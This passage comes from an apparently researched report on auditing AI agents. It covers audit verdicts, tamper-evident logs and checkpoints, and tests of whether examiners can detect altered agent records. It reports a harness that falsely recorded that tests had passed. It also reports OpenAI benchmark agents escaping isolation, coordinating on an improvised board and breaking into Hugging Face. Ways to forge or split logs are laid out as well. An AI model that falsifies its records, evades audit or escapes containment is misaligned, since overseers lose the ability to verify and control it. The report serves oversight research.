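- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied.
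- **Undecidable:** neither of these conditions holds. The auditor names the record that is missing.

An organisation may be tempted to present an undecidable result as a pass. *Operational Identity* (2026), which uses the verdicts pass, fail and indeterminate in a different kind of software audit, treats an indeterminate result the same as something nobody examined. It notes that privacy, security and trade-secret restrictions often produce such results. If auditors counted them as passes, a firm could improve its audit results by withholding records.

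Some questions that a log can't settle now can be settled once it contains more entries. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) describes a method for checking logs against privacy rules, including those in the US health privacy law HIPAA. The method treats each fact as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and returns the remaining conditions to be checked when the log contains more. Suppose a hospital has 30 days to answer a patient's request for her own records. If it hasn't answered by day ten, it's too early to tell whether it will break the rule. By day 31 a complete log can settle the question, but waiting doesn't help if the hospital has lost the record.

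### The March emails

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with the invented firm mentioned earlier, which says that a person approves every external email. The firm's document agent can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. Version 3 of the firm's policy P-7 requires every external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a value computed from the file that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, but one grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

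The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met this policy. This is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts approval in batches. The relevant records are the log the agent writes itself, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

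In State A, the auditor has only the configuration. It shows that the agent has an approval step and can email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. That is a useful finding about permissions, but without a record of the emails, the auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true.

The server logged a user's approval of an email labelled tx-19 at 10:02:11 on 4 March. The agent's log entry followed three seconds later, and the gateway logged the delivery one second after that. All three logs agree on the recipient and the hash, so this email complied. Confirming the March claim still requires matching records for every other delivery.

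**State C** is a confirmation without a grant. On 6 March the agent sent tx-23 to a press address, and the gateway logged the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat interface but no reference to a grant. The server's log is complete for the period when a grant could have been issued, and it contains none that covers this email. The email broke P-7 and therefore contradicts the March claim. The user may still have meant to send the file, since the missing grant is not evidence of what the user intended.

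In **State D**, the agent's entry for tx-31 also lists no grant, but the server lost its log for that hour in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the auditor can't report a breach, and this email is undecidable.

In state E, the agent's signed log passes its integrity check and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for this email, but the claim covers only emails that the agent sent. The verdict on this email is undecidable until another record, such as a gateway entry that identifies the sending program, shows who sent it.

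Neither tx-23 nor the fourth email has a grant on record. They receive different verdicts because only tx-23 appears in the agent's log, which ties it to the agent. If the log had omitted tx-23, that email would have been undecidable too, and the firm would have avoided a contradiction by keeping a worse record. This is a strong reason not to count undecidable results in an operator's favour.

The lost hour in state D could also affect the verdict on tx-23. Because P-7 allows advance approval, someone could have granted approval for tx-23 days before the agent sent it. If the lost hour fell within those days, the missing log might have contained the grant, and tx-23 would be undecidable. Grants that expire quickly reduce this problem because the auditor needs a complete log of a shorter period.

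### What the auditor needs to know about each action

A verdict on the whole month depends on verdicts about individual emails. Nian and colleagues set out five dimensions of auditability, each with two measures, for these individual verdicts.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of necessary fields available for each recorded action |
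| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as approvals and retries, in the record; amount of activity in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Can the record show whether the action complied? | Share of policies the record can decide; delay before a breach becomes apparent |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of chain recovered |
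| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Strength of protection against changes; time needed to verify the record |

The measures come in pairs because a single figure can hide a serious gap. A record that covers 90% of phases might be missing a phase of one step or a phase of a thousand steps.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field and no relevant entry contains it, then however many events the record includes, it can't be used to tell whether anyone followed the policy. P-7 depends on the attachment's hash, so if none of the firm's records contained hashes, the firm could log every email and still be unable to show that any of them complied.

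Recording enough detail need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues cite a tool that checks each call before it runs and writes a signed record, adding a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Some of them built the tool, so independent replication would be valuable. The team hasn't audited a deployed system from start to finish, and it leaves each organisation to decide what score on each measure is good enough.

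### Why the same records must lead to the same verdict

Zhao proves that some records can't settle a claim, whatever method the auditor uses. In the proof, Zhao considers every history of the period that could have produced the available records, and calls a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

The agent's log for March would be the same whether it sent only two emails, both with valid grants, or also sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. A rule that reads only this log must therefore return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

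Records can't settle a claim if two possible histories would leave the same records and the claim is true in only one of them (Lemma 1). A better analyst or a more capable AI model can't get around this by studying the records more closely, because they would be the same in both histories.

### Why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

Proposition 1 shows that a single exception can refute a claim. Suppose a policy requires a grant for every action in scope, the records show one such action, and the grant log contains no grant that covers it. Under Zhao's premises, independent writers are accurate and the audited party never records an action it didn't take, so the action happened. The grant log is complete, so there was no grant. The claim that the policy was followed is therefore false, regardless of the other actions.

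Support is harder because the auditor has to rule out breaches that nobody has seen. No sound rule can return "supported" if an extra breach could always have happened without changing the independent records (Corollary 1). That verdict would be wrong if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the agent could have sent one more unapproved email and left it out of its log. The claim would then be false but the records would be identical, so the verdict must be "undecidable" (Lemma 1).

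The shop faces the same asymmetry. One refund without a grant refutes its claim about March, even if the other 619 had grants. But matching all 620 refunds in the harness log with grants wouldn't support the claim, because the harness may have omitted a 621st, and signing the log wouldn't reveal the omission.

Starting from the bank's list would reveal a 621st refund that went through the bank. But if the agent could also pay refunds as store credit, the bank would have no record of those. An independent record is therefore necessary here but may not be enough. Zhao notes that supporting the claim also requires something like a gateway that no action can bypass.

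### Do the premises hold?

The results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that independent writers accurately record what passes through them and that the audited party can't alter or forge their entries.

The assumption that records are accurate is hard to meet. If an authorisation server dropped grants as OpenAI's platform dropped audit events, approved emails would look like breaches of P-7. Proposition 1 requires a complete grant log to prevent this error, so the auditor needs evidence that the log is complete. A copy of a signed grant kept elsewhere could show that the server had lost an entry.

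The assumption about control depends on whose claim the auditor is testing. Zhao defines the audited party as the agent and the team that runs it, and treats the authorisation server and the mail gateway as independent because other teams run them. That works if the firm wants to check its own agent team. A customer testing the firm's public statement has more reason to treat the whole firm as the audited party. All three logs then belong to the audited party, and by Corollary 1 they can't support the claim. The customer would need records from outside the firm, such as logs from the recipients' mail servers.

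*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. Brandes also proposes four automatic checks for records of decisions but acknowledges that a false record can pass all of them, so establishing that a record is true requires evidence from outside it.

Zhao also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. A firm has little reason to invent a breach of its own policy, but a harness can mistakenly record an action that never happened, as with the refund that timed out. This possibility matters little for tx-23 because the gateway confirms the delivery, though it would matter a great deal if the agent's log were the only evidence that the email existed.

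A further assumption is that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. This was false when a colleague used an open session to approve the €180 refund. In such a case, P-7 would appear to be satisfied even though the named person had not approved the refund.

A claim that was already undecidable stays undecidable when these assumptions are relaxed. If independent writers can make mistakes or collude with the audited party, more histories fit the same records, so an auditor can rule out fewer of them. Verdicts of "supported" and "contradicted" may therefore no longer hold.

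### What the method leaves out

Zhao hasn't tested the method. The proposed test would start with complete records that contain known breaches, then remove fields, entries or the whole independent record. It would measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they wrongly reported a contradiction, and how long each check took. Until someone runs such a test, we won't know how many real claims are undecidable. The number could be large, because few agent actions have an independent record as good as a bank's.

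The standard of proof is also stricter than in professional auditing. A sound rule cannot be wrong in any history that fits the records, whereas the IAASB standard calls for evidence that is "persuasive rather than conclusive". An auditor who finds an agent's log undecidable under Lemma 1 may still have good reason to think a hidden breach unlikely, but cannot express that judgement using the three verdicts.

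They also ignore materiality, meaning whether an error is large enough to matter to the report's readers. One unapproved email contradicts the March claim whether the agent sent four emails or 40,000. Under the IAASB standard, a practitioner can conclude that an organisation complied "in all material respects" despite minor exceptions. An auditor could report the exception and explain how much it matters, since one unapproved email to a press office might matter more than a hundred to the firm's own lawyer.

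Nothing so far accounts for sampling. A verdict of "supported" requires the auditor to check every action, which software can do if the records share identifiers. Checks that need human judgement usually cover only a sample. If 5 of the shop's 620 large refunds lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would miss all five about 60% of the time. A clean sample of that size would therefore be weak evidence that staff had approved every refund.

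Policies that depend on what a text means are even harder to check. Software can check whether a grant names the right recipient, but not reliably whether an email "discloses no identifying information". Zhao's method and the one by Nian and colleagues both cover only rules that software can check from recorded fields.

Much existing regulation falls outside that restriction. HIPAA, for instance, lets a hospital that believes a patient's death was suspicious send the patient's information to the police, and a log can't establish what the hospital believed. Garg and colleagues estimated that software could check every condition in only 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses on sending health information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. The other conditions need a person's judgement, even if the log is complete.

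## Does a tamper-evident log show what happened?

Zhao notes that operators often offer a tamper-evident log as their audit trail. Such a log lets readers detect later changes to its entries. For example, it can show that a shop's log for 4 March hasn't changed since that evening, which matters if a customer disputes a refund in June. It can't show that the log was correct on 4 March or included every refund. How much protection it gives depends mainly on who holds the keys and who keeps a copy of the result.

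### A chain of three refunds

Policy P-7 used a hash to identify each attachment, because the hash changes if the file does. Hashes can reveal changes to log entries in the same way. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records like this in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), so that nobody could backdate a document unnoticed.

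A toy version of a tamper-evident log is small enough to check by hand. Each entry's hash comes from adding the refund in euros to the previous entry's hash, multiplying the sum by 37 and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | Refund | Previous entry's hash, stored in this entry | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 | 000 | 480 |
| 2 | €180 | 480 | 420 |
| 3 | €65 | 420 | 945 |

Suppose someone changes the second refund to €80. The hash of entry 2 becomes 720, because (80 + 480) × 37 = 20,720. Entry 3 still contains 420, so verification fails there. If the forger also replaces the 420 in entry 3 with 720, the hash of entry 3 changes from 945 to 045, and the forged log passes verification unless someone kept a copy of 945.

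With a hash chain alone, a change to the last entry can also go undetected, because no later entry contains its hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a test in which a 10,000-entry log was edited at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed every edit except the one to the final entry. Deletions gave the same result.

The toy function is also weak, because a refund of €1,180 in entry 2 would give the same hash as one of €180. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. But anyone can run these functions, so a forger could still recalculate the rest of the chain.

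### Keys and signatures

A keyed code prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. A forger without the key can't work out the new codes. But checking the log requires the same key, so anyone who can check it can also forge it. A digital signature avoids the problem by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. The shop's customers could then verify its log without being able to forge entries.

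A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the content and that nobody has changed it since. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that it doesn't show whether the content is true or complete. A signature also doesn't show that an entry is new. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) describes a system of signed records showing who decided whether a halted agent could resume. In one test, Fernandez submitted the same signed decision 1,000 times, and the verifier accepted every copy. Once the verifier kept a list of the event numbers it had received, it accepted only the first copy.

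A failed check can have an innocent cause. When Fernandez registered the wrong public key for a signer, all 1,000 of that signer's genuine records failed.

If the shop uses one key all year, someone who steals it in June can rewrite the entries from March. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described forward integrity, the property that a thief with today's key can't alter older entries undetected. The logging machine regularly calculates a new key from the current one, using a function that nobody can run backwards, and deletes the old key. The thief can work out future keys but not the one for March. A trusted party keeps the starting key and can recalculate all the others to check the log. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, applied this idea to machines that an intruder might take over.

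An intruder can still write false entries after the theft, or cut recent entries off the end of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting such a cut requires a copy on another machine. Forward integrity also gives little protection against the shop itself. If the shop secretly kept the starting key, it could recalculate every later key and rewrite the whole year's entries.

### Checking one entry among a million

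To confirm that an entry belongs to a hash chain, an auditor has to recalculate every hash after it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash remains, called the root.

To check entry 3 in a log of eight entries, the auditor needs the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. These three hashes are called an inclusion proof. The auditor uses them with entry 3 to recalculate the root, and if the result matches the log's root, entry 3 is in the log. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The auditor can check the €180 refund without seeing any other customer's data.

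A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to a log. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The shop supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines this with the saved root, and the result should equal the new root. If the shop had changed any of the first four entries, the result wouldn't match the new root. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how to produce both kinds of proof efficiently for a growing log in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009).

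### A copy outside the operator's control

The consistency proof works only because the auditor saved the old root. Similarly, the forgery in the toy chain fails if someone outside the shop saved the 945. Such a saved value is called a checkpoint, and it stops even the key holder from rewriting earlier entries undetected.

In Zhao's March example, nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint of the agent's signed log, so the auditor can't rule out that the firm deleted the entry for the fourth email and rebuilt the chain.

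A timestamp authority is an outside service that signs a hash of the log together with the current time. The timestamp shows that the log existed in that form by that time, but not when the events in it took place. If the harness records at 17:00 that an employee approved a refund at 14:04, and the authority stamps the log at 18:00, the stamp proves only that the claim existed by 18:00.

The key holder can still rewrite anything logged since the last checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that for an agent that takes one action per second, a checkpoint every 1,000 actions leaves about 17 minutes of the log exposed. If the shop sends a checkpoint once a day, up to a day of the log is exposed.

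The shop could also keep two versions of its log, each of which would pass every internal check, and show one to a customer and the other to a regulator. Bindschaedler and colleagues created such split logs at ten different points. Neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any of them, but comparison with published checkpoints exposed all ten.

They published their checkpoints on a public blockchain, which they recommend for parties who haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. They accept that a timestamp authority or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. They didn't test these alternatives against their own system.

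| Method | What a passed check shows | Whom it stops | Who can still get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | The entries fit together | Someone who edits an earlier entry and nothing else | Anyone who can rewrite the rest of the chain |
| Keyed chain | Someone with the key produced these entries in this order | Anyone without the key | Anyone with the key, including those who check the log |
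| Signed chain | The holder of the private key signed these entries | Anyone without the private key | The signer |
| Changing keys (forward integrity) | Entries from before a theft are unchanged | Someone who steals today's key | Anyone who kept the starting key |
| Merkle tree with a saved root | An entry is in the log; the log has only grown | An operator who edits entries after the auditor saved the root | An operator who shows different roots to different readers |
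| Outside checkpoint or timestamp | The log existed in this form by a certain time | The key holder, for entries before the checkpoint | The key holder, for later entries; an outside party who colludes |

None of these methods reveals an event that nobody entered or an entry that was false from the start.

### Two tests that seem to disagree

In another test, Fernandez tried five attacks on ten-entry logs protected by a keyed chain: changing a field in a middle entry, removing the middle entry, swapping the first two entries, replacing a code with random characters, and forging the first entry while updating the second to match. He repeated each attack 100 times, and the check detected all 500 attempts. Even the forgery failed, because without the key the forger couldn't produce a valid code for the first entry.

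The mathematics predicts a perfect score, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed. The simulated forger never had the key and never removed entries from the end of the chain. The first nine entries of a ten-entry chain are themselves a valid chain, although Fernandez writes that any deletion breaks the chain. Detecting that the tenth is missing requires a separate count or a checkpoint.

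Dai and colleagues got the opposite result when they made the coding harness aider falsify its own record. The record's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, including 14 where aider left out the model's reply and 14 where it added an invented sentence. In one run with an added sentence, the record ended by reporting that the tests had passed, which the model had never written. A ledger kept outside the harness exposed the falsification in all 28 runs.

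The results are consistent because a chain shows whether the log has changed since the harness wrote it. Fernandez changed entries after the chain covered them, so the log no longer matched the original. Aider's records were already false when the chain first covered them.

Zhao's Corollary 3 extends Corollary 1 to sealed logs. Signatures, hash chains and even outside checkpoints of the operator's own entries can't justify a verdict of "supported" if an extra breach could have happened without changing any independent record.

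For example, if the harness left an unapproved store-credit refund out of the log, every entry, signature and checkpoint would be the same as if the refund had never happened, so the log would still pass verification.

The corollary covers only omissions, not the sentences that aider invented, because Zhao's model assumes that the operator never makes up entries.

Zhao cites a September 2026 IETF draft that requires audit records to be tamper-evident. The draft's minimum fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A tamper-evident log with all the minimum fields could therefore still not show whom the agent emailed.

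### Where agent logging systems keep the key

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three had an append-only log written by the framework, and one of these added a checksum. The other 13 had no such log. The researchers used a language model to classify the frameworks from their source code. A second model, from another company, gave the same classification for 15 of the 16 and also classified none as having an independently checkable record.

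Three designs from 2026 would add stronger protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that adds each tool call to a hash chain, groups every 100 calls into a Merkle tree and posts a checkpoint to a blockchain. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that packages the record of a whole agent run into a signed file called a capsule. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a system for coding agents. When a developer commits code (saves it to the project's history), the system signs a statement containing the hashes of the logs from the agent sessions that produced the code.

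| Design | Where the signing key sits | What it seals, and when | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | With the operator's software that posts checkpoints | Each tool call when recorded; a checkpoint every 100 calls | Median of 48 microseconds per call, against 20 for plain logging; 512 bytes per call, against 272 |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | With the organisation's key custodian; signing happens outside the agent's process | Batches of events on collection; then the whole capsule, with an outside timestamp | Measurable, but noisy on the test machine |
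| Kainan and Hershman | With software attached to the harness | Session logs, at the commit | None reported; the paper doesn't report the system in operation |

In all three, the key stays with the organisation whose agent is under audit. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds it can sign a false capsule, and that no later check will detect this. Signing outside the agent's process protects the key from the agent but not from the organisation. NovaFabric also has independent witnesses sign the checkpoints of its Merkle log, which makes it harder for the organisation to show different auditors different histories. However, the witnesses see only what reached the log, so they cannot confirm that it matches what the agent did.

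Someone could also alter a log before it is sealed. NovaFabric first saves events to a local file, and the agent's process may finish before the collecting software signs them. In an example from Kainan and Hershman, work starts at 08:51 and the system creates the signed statement at 09:11. If someone edited a session log during those 20 minutes, the signature would cover the edited version. Kainan and Hershman therefore call for storing logs where the agent can't reach them. A signature also doesn't prevent someone from deleting the evidence afterwards, so they would have the release system reject any code whose evidence is missing.

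Sealing itself adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe 48 microseconds as added time, but that includes the 20 that plain logging already took, so their system added less than 30. The slowest 1% of calls took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the system was building and signing a checkpoint. The researchers estimate blockchain fees of $2.30 per 100,000 calls on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Most of the tests used artificial workloads, though 38 events from real coding runs showed a similar pattern.

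Capturing everything is much harder. In tests, NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and every expected call through its supported tool protocol. But its average completeness was only 65% across all the types of evidence that ten test scenarios should have produced. The tests also revealed that three types of event were going unrecorded without warning, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since fixed. The system deliberately drops events when local storage is full so that logging never stalls the agent. A capsule with such gaps can still carry a valid signature. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

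Sealing can also conflict with a duty to erase personal data, because deleting a customer's name from an entry breaks the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid breaking the chain by encrypting the content and storing it separately, with only its hash and basic details in the chain. Destroying the encryption key then makes the content unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The operator has to destroy or replace the key for the whole batch, because anyone who has it can recalculate the keys for individual entries. The team doesn't claim that this always satisfies European data protection law.

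### Can hardware attestation close the gap?

Some processors offer hardware attestation, which means they can run software in a protected area and sign a hash of it. An outsider can compare this hash with that of the published version to confirm which program was running. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using attestation for the gateway that handles an agent's tool calls. A customer would then have evidence, beyond the shop's word, that the shop was running an unmodified recorder. The customer would still have to trust the chip and its keys. Bindschaedler's team leaves this to future work, and NovaFabric doesn't attest the machine that captures its records, so neither project provides test results.

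Attestation would probably have helped with the falsified aider records. The altered harness would have had a different hash from the published one, so a reader who checked would have had reason to reject its output. It wouldn't have helped with SWE-agent, which lost tool calls when Dai and colleagues ran it exactly as released, because the hash would have matched. Nor would it reveal actions that bypass the gateway, such as payments an agent makes using its own password for the payment service.

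### Why seal a log at all?

The strongest reason to seal a log is that people usually don't know in advance which entries will matter. On the evening of 4 March, nobody at the shop knows that a customer will dispute the €180 refund in June. If the shop sends out a checkpoint that night, it can't change the entry once the complaint arrives. To deceive the customer, it would need to have falsified the entry before it had an obvious reason to.

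Zhao's corollary limits only which claims a sealed log can support. The log can still help to contradict a claim, because a breach recorded in it stays there. If the firm in Zhao's example deleted the agent's entry for the press email, the claim would change from contradicted to undecidable, but an outside checkpoint would expose the deletion.

Sealing also makes honest corrections easier to trust. If the log records a €180.00 refund as €18.00, the shop can add a correcting entry and leave the original in place, so that the next auditor sees both. If an agent can write to its own log, a checkpoint stored elsewhere exposes any changes the agent makes to earlier entries.

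Independent records need the same protection, because their keepers can edit them too. Dai and colleagues therefore made edits detectable in the outside ledger that exposed the 28 falsified records. Each row contains the hash of the previous row, and a public service timestamps the latest row.

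## Can an investigator tell from the record alone what happened?

When someone disputes what an agent did, the investigation usually starts after the run has ended. If a customer complains in June about the coffee machine refund, nobody can replay the March conversation, and the harness's transcript may be the only account of what the agent saw and did. The investigator has to work out what happened and judge whether the transcript is accurate.

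Dai and colleagues used coding runs for which they already knew the answers to test how well readers do both tasks. In August 2026, three outside investigators had to do the same tasks without knowing the answers. They had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### A benchmark that tests the reader

The Hearsay benchmark scores how well someone else can reconstruct an agent's work from the record, whereas most agent benchmarks score how well the agent did the work. Five coding harnesses each ran 14 tasks twice, for at most seven minutes per run, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, giving 140 primary runs. Eight of the tasks recreate failures from real software operations in small new projects with invented data, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. Dai and colleagues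 then repeated the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5.

The examiners were three models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A panel of human volunteers did some of the same work. An examiner received the record of one run, the output of the failing test from before the agent started, and a list of the code changes at the end. The harness hadn't written the last two. The examiner had to list the agent's steps, name the fault the agent was dealing with, and say whether anyone had altered the record.

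It also had to quote the passages that supported each answer. A fixed rule located each quotation and labelled it by author: the agent, the harness storing a tool's output, or someone outside the harness. In one run, a tool's output confirmed that a test file hadn't changed, and the agent then wrote that all checks had passed. A quotation from the tool's output counts as corroborated, while a quotation of the agent's sentence counts as narration because it shows only what the agent claimed.

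This standard is generous because the harness stored the tool's output and could have changed it. The researchers therefore counted how many quotations came from material written outside the harness as well.

### Right answers, overrated evidence

The examiners were good at naming the fault. They did much worse when asked what their answers rested on.

| Examiner | Runs in which it named the fault | Quotations it called corroborated | Quotations the rule found corroborated | Gap in points |
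|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91% | 87% | 69% | 18 |
| Gemini | 74% | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| DeepSeek | 81% | 94% | 48% | 46 |

The record clearly helped examiners identify the fault. No examiner named it in more than 17% of runs from the final code alone. Claude named it in 64% of runs with only the two outside items, and in 91% with only the harness's record. Five volunteers each read one record per task, and a majority named the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks. These scores may be somewhat high, because AI graders marked the answers, and three people who marked a sample of the same answers were stricter.

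An investigator can identify the fault and still not know much of what happened during the run. The researchers checked the examiners' lists of steps against actions that their test environment had recorded. The examiners rarely invented steps, but the typical list included only 33% to 40% of the recorded actions. Auditors often need the missing details. In the refund case, the bank entry and the customer's complaint already show that €180 left the account because of a broken coffee machine. To find out whether the agent looked at the photo first, an auditor needs to know what happened in the middle of the run.

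The gap in the last column matters more for audits than the scores for naming the fault. Gemini classed nearly all of its evidence as having support beyond the agent's own words, but less than half did. The rule couldn't find 4% of Claude's quotations, 7% of Gemini's and 15% of DeepSeek's anywhere in the material. Between 16% and 22% of quotations came from outside the harness, partly because the design gave the examiners only two outside items to quote.

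To check whether the labelling rule was wrong, five people judged 100 of the quotations. They agreed with the rule on 82 and couldn't find the passage for ten. The rule had counted another seven as corroborated, but the judges considered them narration. They disagreed in the opposite direction on only one, so if anything the rule understates the gap. The gap also appeared in new data. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude would overrate its evidence by at least 10 points, and the actual figure was 30.

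An investigator therefore can't rely on an AI reader to say which parts of its report are well supported. Giving the examiners an extra source of evidence, a ledger kept outside the harness, changed the share of primary runs in which they named the fault by no more than about two percentage points.

### Can a reader spot an altered record?

To test this, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, either removing an entry, altering one (for example, by turning a failed test into a pass), or adding one for something that never happened. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The results therefore apply to careful falsification, and cruder changes would be easier to catch.

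Each model then judged every original and every altered copy separately. Twenty volunteers shared the same task, with three people judging each record and the majority deciding. The second and third columns below give the results. The last two apply those results to a case in which 5% of an organisation's records have been altered.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Chance that a flagged record is altered | Chance that a record passed as clean is altered |
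|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 49% | 5% | 34% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek | 49% | 20% | 11% | 3.2% |
| Gemini | 85% | 42% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% | 16% | 3.6% |

If Claude checks 10,000 records, of which 500 have been altered, it flags 49% of the altered records, or 245, and misses 255. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 clean records, or 475. Of the 720 flagged records, 245 are altered, which is 34%. Claude passes the other 9,280 as clean, though 255 of them, or about 2.7%, are altered.

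A flag from Claude is therefore worth following up, although about two in three will be false alarms. A clean verdict is weak evidence that a record is unaltered, because it lowers the chance of alteration only from 5% to 2.7%. The 34% chance that a flagged record is altered is also uncertain, because the false-alarm rate comes from 115 clean records. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 2.4%, which would raise that chance to about 52%, or as high as 10.9%, which would lower it to about 19%.

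Gemini detected the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged most records, whether altered or not. Among the records with the smallest changes, it flagged 97% of the altered copies and 83% of the clean originals. Claude's detection rate stayed between 44% and 53% whatever the size of the change.

Every reader was better at noticing invented entries than missing ones. Claude flagged 66% of the copies with an invented entry and 39% of those with a missing one, while DeepSeek flagged 80% and 22% respectively. An invented entry can conflict with the entries around it, but a log usually still looks orderly after an entry is removed.

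Claude's answers also depended on how the question was worded. Dai and colleagues gave it records that the coding harness aider had falsified as it wrote them. When they asked whether each record was a faithful account of the run, Claude objected to all 14 that contained an invented sentence. When they asked only what had happened, it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. Asking whether the record was faithful didn't help with omissions. Claude objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and to 5 of 13 honest ones, a difference too small to be useful.

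Newer models may well do better, and professional investigators might outperform the human panel, whose members were acquaintances of the researchers. Yang and colleagues' detector of unfaithful claims did better, but its task was easier because the evidence against each claim was in the same record. By Zhao's Lemma 1, however, no reader can detect an alteration that leaves a record looking exactly like an honest one.

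Real investigators do have one advantage over these readers, which is that they can ask for more material.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they improvised a message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked with them under contract.

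OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It chose the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI had requested one of these, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour.

The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. The chosen dates also excluded the agents' use of message boards during training since May and most of their intrusion into OpenAI's systems, which continued after 13 July. A regulator could therefore learn a good deal from the report about what the agents did, but hardly anything about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

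The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI decided what to provide. They also couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. But OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it described as unredacted, including the agents' written reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

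OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The report opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. Readers still have to trust the investigators on this, but that is better than having to trust the company that made the cuts.

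The team accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. Wijk and colleagues also knew that a report a company disliked could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but the factual claims probably deserve more confidence than the report's emphasis and tone. OpenAI also commented on the emphasis and tone before publication.

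### How the investigators got the right transcripts

On the first visit, the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A search like this finds activity the searcher already knows about, so it can't show how much it missed.

The team could estimate this because OpenAI had also given it a copy of the message board. On the second visit, the team picked 100 messages at random and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI searched in more detail and found the agents behind six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

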